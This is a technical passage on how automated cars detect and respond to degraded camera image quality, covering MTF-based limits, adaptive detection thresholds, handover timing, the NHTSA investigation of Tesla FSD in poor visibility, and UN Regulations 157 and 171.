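Once a manufacturer has a quality measure that tracks recall reasonably well, it can use tests to set a limit. Suppose the detector must find at least 80 percent of pedestrians at 50 metres in each frame, as in the crossing study. Engineers take sharp recordings with 400 pedestrians at that distance and blur them to five levels. They check each level by measuring the MTF of a test chart blurred in the same way. The detector runs at the confidence setting it uses in the car, because average precision does not show the share of pedestrians missed at that setting. The figures in this table are invented, and the last column is for a later version of the detector.

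| MTF at the chosen fineness | Recall, current version | Recall, updated version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 92% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 95% |
| 0.4 | 88% | 87% |
| 0.3 | 80% | 70% |
| 0.2 | 62% | 45% |

For the current version, the calculation has three steps:

1. The measured recall reaches 80 percent at an MTF of 0.3.
2. With 400 pedestrians, the true recall could be about 3.3 percentage points lower than the measured one (at 95 percent confidence). The engineers therefore look for a measured recall of 83.3 percent, which a straight line between the neighbouring rows puts at an MTF of 0.34.
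3. If the instrument that measures the MTF in the factory can be wrong by 0.03, the limit has to be 0.37.

A factory limit needs a further margin for ageing, and a monitor's threshold needs one for the time the car takes to react. The limit applies only to blur, so noise and loss of contrast need their own curves. Testing five levels of all three in every combination takes 125 tests. Engineers can run them all on the same 400 pedestrians, so this mostly takes computing time, but the result depends heavily on how typical those pedestrians are.

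With many more quality levels, engineers can fit a smooth curve instead of joining points. In their 2024 study, Wolf and colleagues used

performance = β₁ × e^(β₂(x − β₃)) + β₄x + β₅

where x is the optical quality and the five β values come from the data. The exponential term describes the steep loss at poor quality, and the β₄ term describes the gentle slope at good quality. They also calculated a confidence band around the curve. A cautious manufacturer would set the limit where the lower edge of the band, not the curve itself, meets the requirement. When x was the MTF at 0.25 cycles per pixel, the fitted curve predicted performance hardly better than a simple average did, and the band was wide at poor quality. A weak measure therefore costs money as well as certainty, because the manufacturer has to set a stricter limit and scrap more good cameras.

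### When the detector changes

The updated detector in the table is better on sharp images and would pass an ordinary regression test made up mostly of them. But a camera measured at 0.37 may have a true MTF of 0.34, where the new version finds only about 77 percent of pedestrians. Repeating the three steps for the new version gives a limit of 0.41. The manufacturer can send a new monitor threshold with the update, but it cannot sharpen the lenses in cars already sold. For cars whose cameras measured between 0.37 and 0.41, it would have to keep the old detector, restrict the function, or train the new version on blurrier images before releasing it. If an update instead makes the detector more tolerant of blur, a monitor with the old threshold will raise needless alarms.

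After retraining, a detector can perform worse with a sharper camera. Wolf and colleagues found that their network performed best at the average level of blur in its training images and less well on perfectly sharp ones. If a manufacturer retrains its detector mainly on images from a new, blurrier camera, older cars with sharper cameras may lose performance although their measured quality has not changed. The tested quality range therefore needs an upper limit as well as a lower one. Wolf and colleagues recommend training on each level of blur in proportion to how often it is measured in real parts.

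The same images tend to be hard for different detectors. When Wang and colleagues repeatedly split their models into two random groups, the two groups' ratings of the same images had an average rank correlation of 0.96 for object detection. But detectors that rank images in the same order can still need different limits. This is true of the two versions in the table, even though the recall of both falls with every step down in MTF. A manufacturer can therefore keep the same quality measure from one version to the next, but it has to measure the recall curve again before every release.

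## What the vehicle should do when quality falls

Recognizing that the image is too poor for the detector protects people only if the car then responds safely and in time. Possible responses range from spraying water on the lens to stopping the car, and they differ in how long they take and how much harm they do when triggered by a false alarm.

Safety engineers classify responses to a fault by how much of the function remains. A fail-operational system keeps working fully, for example by switching from a camera to a lidar. A fail-degraded system continues with reduced function. A fail-safe system gives up its function and moves to a safe state, which for a car usually means standing still.

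| Response | What it can remedy | Time needed | Certainty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean or heat the lens | Mud, salt, ice, condensation | Seconds for a water jet, often minutes for a heater | Low, since a false alarm costs only some washer fluid or electricity |
| Adjust the camera | Motion blur, noise, wrong exposure | A few frames, once the cause is known | High about the cause, since the wrong adjustment makes the image worse |
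| Detect more cautiously | Faint pedestrians the detector would otherwise discard | One frame | Moderate, since a false alarm can cause needless braking |
| Slow down | A shorter detection distance | One second or more | Moderate, since slow cars are a hazard on fast roads |
| Hand over to a driver | Anything the driver can see better than the camera | One or two seconds if the driver is watching, about ten if not | High, since drivers learn to ignore needless requests |
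| Stop | Hazards ahead, but not traffic from behind | Several seconds | High, since a stopped car can cause a crash itself |

A car can combine several of these responses. For example, it could wash the lens on weak evidence that image quality has fallen, then slow down if the next second of images is no better.

### Cleaning the lens and adjusting the camera

Cleaning is the only response in the table that removes dirt. Cameras that the wipers don't reach need their own nozzle, but a water jet also blocks the view. A car at 60 km/h travels 8 metres during a half-second wash, so it should wash its cameras when the road ahead is clear and never wash all the forward ones at once. Cleaning also helps to find the cause, because if the image is still poor afterwards, the problem is probably a scratch, fog or a fault in the camera.

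The US road safety agency NHTSA makes a similar distinction in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla about crashes in poor visibility. The agency defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle cannot clear itself. It notes that wipers can deal with rain, headlights with darkness, and a change of exposure with light shining into the camera. A shorter exposure keeps the sensor from saturating, but it does not improve contrast, because it reduces the light from the pedestrian, the road and the salt film by the same factor. In the winter example, the contrast would still be 0.04.

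Ordinary cameras usually adjust their exposure to reach a certain average brightness, regardless of what the detector needs. In *Monitoring and Adapting the Physical State of a Camera for Autonomous Vehicles*, Wischow, Gallego and colleagues (2023) built a camera that adjusts itself to suit the detector. They focused on motion blur and noise because a camera can reduce one by accepting more of the other. Halving the exposure time halves the motion blur. Doubling the gain (the amplification of the signal) then restores the brightness, but in the worst case it also doubles the noise.

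The system needs some preparation before use:

1. Engineers add known amounts of blur and noise to labelled driving images.
2. They run the detector on these images and record its average precision at each combination of blur and noise. The result is a map of how well the detector copes.

While the vehicle drives, two neural networks estimate the blur and noise in small patches of the image. The system finds the current position on the map and changes exposure and gain to move towards a better one.

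A blurrier image is sometimes better for detection if it has less noise. In a simulated scene with a moving camera, a 4-millisecond exposure at ISO 400 produced about 3 pixels of blur and a noise level of 20 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. Changing to 16 milliseconds and ISO 100 increased the blur to 12 pixels and cut the noise to 5. The YOLOv4 detector's confidence scores for the two cars in the scene roughly doubled. On the team's map, the change raises YOLOv4's average precision for cars from about 14 to 24. For pedestrians and a different detector, Faster R-CNN, the same change lowers it from about 20 to 18. No single camera setting is therefore ideal for everything, and a car's engineers have to decide which objects matter most.

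Wischow and colleagues also drove a small robot through a dimly lit car park. The detector's average precision for cars was 26 percent with the camera's built-in exposure control, 48 percent with fixed settings chosen by hand, and 61 percent after the system had adjusted those settings. The built-in control had lengthened the exposure to brighten the image, which blurred it, so brightness was clearly the wrong target here. Each result rests on about 200 cars in one car park, so the size of the gain elsewhere is uncertain.

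The robot's computer took about three seconds to estimate blur and noise. In that time the robot travels 9 metres at its top speed of 11 km/h, while a car at 60 km/h would travel 50 metres. A faster computer would shorten the delay, since the blur estimate took only 0.24 seconds on a workstation. Preparing the image patches one after another took most of that time.

Noise can also distort the blur estimate, because it looks like the fine detail that blur removes. For one medium amount of defocus, raising the noise level from 0 to 10 increased the average error in the estimated MTF from 0.6 to 60 percentage points. The researchers suppress the noise by deliberately blurring the image a little more, then subtract the effect of this known blur from the estimate. They recommend checking the noise before trusting any blur estimate. None of this helps against mud or salt, although the same approach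 could control a focus motor, a cooler or the headlights.

### Detecting more cautiously

A detector reports an object only when its confidence exceeds a threshold, which developers set between 0 and 1. In July 2026, Kees, Hoemann and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center proposed lowering this threshold whenever the image is poor. Their paper, *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems*, presents the result as a fail-degraded system. The detector keeps running at the lower threshold so that it misses fewer people, although it also raises more false alarms.

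The researchers consider automatic emergency braking in a highly automated car. They argue that hitting an unprotected person is worse than braking unnecessarily and being hit from behind, because the car's body protects its occupants. They add that a missed pedestrian is a silent error. A second sensor can check a pedestrian that the detector has reported, but nothing prompts it to check a road that appears empty.

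The system first calculates twelve statistics for each image. Four describe the pixel values (mean brightness, a logarithmic version of it, contrast and skewness), and two describe colour (colourfulness and saturation). The others are sharpness, signal-to-noise ratio, the shares of very bright and very dark pixels, and two measures of how the image divides into coarse and fine detail.

Separate limits on the twelve numbers would miss unusual combinations, such as a bright image with hardly any contrast. The system therefore uses a normalizing flow, a neural network that works equally well in both directions. During training it learns to convert the twelve statistics of ordinary driving images into twelve new numbers, z, that follow a standard bell curve. The researchers can then calculate how common any combination of statistics was in the training images:

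L = log |det J| − ½‖z‖² − 6 log(2π)

The middle term lowers the score of an image whose new numbers lie far from the centre of the bell curve. The first term corrects for how much the network stretches or squeezes the space of statistics at that point (J is the matrix of the network's derivatives). L is the logarithm of a density, so it can be well above zero. If L is 10 lower for one image than for another, images like the first were about 22,000 times rarer in training.

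The last step converts L into the detector's confidence threshold:

threshold = ½ tanh(0.15(L − 33)) + ½, but never more than 0.7

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so the threshold rises smoothly from 0 towards the cap. Suppose the detector detects a faint shape as a pedestrian with 30 percent confidence.

| L | Result of the formula | Threshold used | Faint shape at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
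| 23 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Reported |
| 33 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Discarded |
| 43 | 0.95 | 0.70 | Discarded |

The cap applies whenever L is above about 35.8. Since the researchers set the value of 33 at roughly the median for the training images, about half of those images get a threshold of 0.5 or less. The system therefore becomes more cautious on typical images, even when nothing is wrong with the camera.

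The researchers checked the score by adding darkness, noise, dirt, blur, lens flare and a shutter fault to five images, at ten levels of intensity. L changed with all six, though at very different rates. When they trained the flow on the internal features of a standard image network instead of the twelve statistics, it could not reliably recognise any of the six problems.

They then tested two pedestrian detectors on BDD100K's driving images, first with a fixed threshold of 0.7 and then with the adjustable one. The table shows averages per image.

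| Detector | Recall, fixed | Recall, adjustable | Precision, fixed | Precision, adjustable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv11 | 0.428 | 0.474 | 0.996 | 0.984 |
| DETR | 0.605 | 0.627 | 0.366 | 0.349 |

For YOLOv11, recall improved on 377 images and precision fell on only 25, but the average miss rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent, so the detector still missed more than half of the pedestrians. Even at the fixed threshold, only about 37 percent of DETR's detections were correct, and a car that braked for every false alarm would be unusable.

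The comparison also doesn't show how much of the gain comes from measuring image quality. At a threshold of 0.7, YOLOv11 hardly ever reported a pedestrian who was not there, so there was room to lower the threshold for every image. A fairer test would compare the adjustable threshold with a lower fixed one that gives the same precision. If recall were also the same, the car would not need the twelve statistics.

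There is still reason to expect some benefit from the quality score. If confidence values were accurate, the best threshold would depend only on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. A threshold of 0.05 would be right if a miss were 19 times as bad, and this ratio doesn't change when the lens gets dirty. Lowering the threshold on poor images therefore makes sense mainly if the detector's confidence values for real pedestrians in them are too low. The experiments suggest they are, because in images with low quality scores the detector missed many people, but nearly all its detections were real.

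L measures how unusual an image is, not how bad it is. The flow was trained on images of American roads, and it gave many European driving images a lower score, although nothing suggests that the cameras were defective. A car sold in another country might therefore always detect too cautiously. Like other whole-image scores, L can also miss a small spot of mud, and the researchers plan to apply the method to individual parts of the image.

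They also point out that when the image is completely ruined, the threshold approaches zero, so the detector always reports a pedestrian ahead and the car never moves. At an L of 13, the threshold is already 0.0025. A manufacturer would have to set a lower limit for L at which the car stops using cautious detection and does something else.

### Slowing down

Driving more slowly lets the car stop within a shorter distance, so it can make up for a detector that no longer finds people far away. The car has to stop within the distance d at which the detector still works:

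d = v × t + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed, t is the time for detecting and deciding, and a is the braking rate. With the figures from the crossing study (1.5 seconds, and braking that takes off 20 km/h every second), a detection distance of 50 metres allows 60 km/h. If fog or dirt cuts the distance to 23 metres, the car may drive at only about 35 km/h. Braking from 60 to 35 km/h takes 1.25 seconds and 16 metres, so the car has to start well before the detection distance has shrunk that far.

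To use the formula, the car has to convert measured quality into a detection distance, which requires recall curves for people of different sizes. It also needs a minimum speed, because a car travelling at 35 km/h on a motorway is in danger from the traffic behind it, particularly if the same fog hides it from other drivers. If the detection distance is too short to drive safely at the minimum speed, the car has to pull off the road or hand over control.

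### Handing over to a driver

In a car with driver assistance, the driver is responsible throughout, so the system can switch itself off and warn the driver. Some systems, such as automatic emergency braking, work in the background, and without one the driver still has an ordinary car. A US rule would require these systems to detect and report their own malfunctions. Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that NHTSA proposed in November 2026 to move the rule's deadline from 2029 to 2031.

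The warning matters more when the system steers and brakes continuously, because drivers then pay less attention. Tesla's camera-only Full Self-Driving (FSD) is such a system, and the driver must supervise it at all times. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024 after four reports of FSD crashes in reduced visibility.

By March 2026, the agency had identified nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured. IT之家's *特斯拉就首例FSD行人致命事故达成和解，NHTSA调查持续深入* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the fatal crash. In November 2023, a Tesla Model Y driving on FSD hit a 71-year-old woman who had got out of her vehicle on an Arizona highway to help direct traffic after an accident in sun glare. Tesla settled with her family in 2026.

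When Tesla began to drop radar in 2021, it introduced what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, which should detect when the cameras can't see well enough and warn the driver. NHTSA's investigation concerns this system. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA's summary of the first stage, reports that in the crashes reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's records also revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

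An alert that comes too late helps little more than no alert. Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h when dust hides a stopped vehicle. The monitor needs half a second to detect the dust and another half second to alert the driver, who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared. The car travels 69 metres before the brakes act and 55 metres afterwards, about 125 metres in all. If the alert came only one second before the crash, the car would hit the stopped vehicle before this driver reached the brake pedal.

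Tesla began to develop an update to the monitor in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Raw sensor values cannot recover detail from a saturated pixel, although Tesla said in 2025 that counting photons directly from the sensor eliminates the effects of glare.

In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles. The agency must take this step before it can seek a recall (Chakraborty, 2026, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*). NHTSA now questions the monitor both as Tesla first released it and after the update, and is examining six more recent incidents.

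In their July 2026 letter, the investigators asked Tesla how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction after it comes into view, how long it then takes to issue an alert, and how long after the alert FSD disengages. They also asked how often the monitor is right and wrong, and which conditions it cannot recognise. A safety case that relies on handing over to the driver needs the same information.

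In the letter, NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed its alert for degraded FSD from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024. The agency asks what Tesla did to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the system miss more hazards. A manufacturer under pressure from annoyed customers can easily make its alerts rarer and quieter until they no longer work. The letter also lists public statements by Tesla and Elon Musk, including Musk's "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". A driver who believes this has little reason to watch the road more closely in fog.

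The investigators also asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which they consider relevant to Tesla's understanding of cameras' limits. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave the company more time for some of them, and the analysis was still open at that point.

The investigation shows that a quality monitor in the field can miss a degradation or report it too late. It cannot show how often either happens, because the nine cases are all crashes and leave out drives on which the monitor gave a timely warning. NHTSA also believes that some crashes may be missing, because gaps in Tesla's data and labels prevented a uniform search.

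### What the UN rules require

Many countries outside the United States approve cars under UN regulations, which treat supervised and unsupervised driving separately. UN Regulation 171, in force since 2024, covers assistance systems that the driver must supervise. It requires these systems to inform the driver when they detect that they have reached their limits.

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself on motorways and the driver may look away from the road. It originally applied up to 60 km/h, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. Several of its requirements concern the condition of the sensors:

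- The manufacturer has to declare how far ahead the system can detect, which must be at least 46 metres for speeds up to 60 km/h.
- The car has to detect conditions that shorten this distance and compensate for them, for example by slowing down, by handing control back or by refusing to switch the system on.
- The manufacturer has to provide evidence that wear and ageing will not reduce detection below the required minimum during the vehicle's life.
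- The system has to check itself continuously. The regulation's example is to confirm, after the car starts, that the sensors have detected at least one object at the declared distance or beyond.

These rules are stricter about ageing than most published safety cases for pedestrian detectors. The rules specify results in metres and leave the limits for sharpness, noise and contrast to the manufacturer. The suggested self-check is sensible because it tests the whole chain from lens to detector. But detecting one distant object on the left as the vehicle leaves the garage doesn't show that the system can detect a pedestrian on the right after a lorry has splashed the camera.

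When the system can't continue, it asks the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must stop itself, normally starting to brake no sooner than ten seconds after the request. It should brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared. At 60 km/h the car covers 167 metres in the ten seconds and another 35 while braking at that limit. At 130 km/h the two distances are 361 and 163 metres, more than half a kilometre in total.

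The car must cover all of that distance with a camera that may already be failing. If the camera gets worse gradually, an early request to the driver leaves enough usable range to keep driving. If mud covers the lens all at once, the car needs other sensors or another camera to stay in its lane and avoid the vehicle in front for at least 14 seconds. The regulation allows the car to begin stopping immediately after a severe failure, but stopping also takes time and requires some knowledge of the road. A car can therefore hand over safely only if it still has some perception.

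The UN has also drafted a broader regulation on automated driving for adoption in 2026. It relies much more on the manufacturer's safety case and on monitoring vehicles in use. It would require the car to recognise when it is about to leave its operational design domain or when something has failed, and to be able to reach a safe state without a person's help.

### Driving without a driver

A driverless car has to manage every response itself. Stopping is the last resort, and it isn't always safe. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reports two fatal US crashes in which Teslas with driver assistance switched on were standing still in live traffic lanes. Tesla redacted the reasons from its reports, so outsiders can't tell whether poor images contributed. Whatever the cause, the crashes weaken the argument that needless braking is a minor error,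 because stopping for a false alarm on a fast road can kill someone, as can failing to detect a pedestrian.

A car has to keep driving for longer to reach a safer stopping place. A car that stops in its lane needs working perception for a few seconds, while one that drives to a car park may need it for several minutes. Driverless cars therefore need a fail-degraded mode more than assisted ones. Slower driving, cautious detection and a second type of sensor can together give the car enough time to get off the road.

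Operators of driverless fleets have some advantages over private owners. They can clean and inspect every camera at the depot each day, choose which streets their cars use, and suspend service before a storm arrives. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, equips its cars with wipers and washers for the sensors. In its public safety report, the company says that a car must be able to stop safely when the weather changes in a way that would affect safe driving. Waymo has also described using its cars as mobile weather stations that estimate fog density from their own sensor data. One car can then warn others before they reach the fog.

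Weather affects many cars at once. If a dust storm crosses a city and every driverless car in it stops within a minute, the cars may block junctions and hold up ambulances, even if each has done what its safety case requires. An operator can reduce this risk by withdrawing cars gradually as visibility falls, which means requiring much better visibility to start a trip than to finish one.
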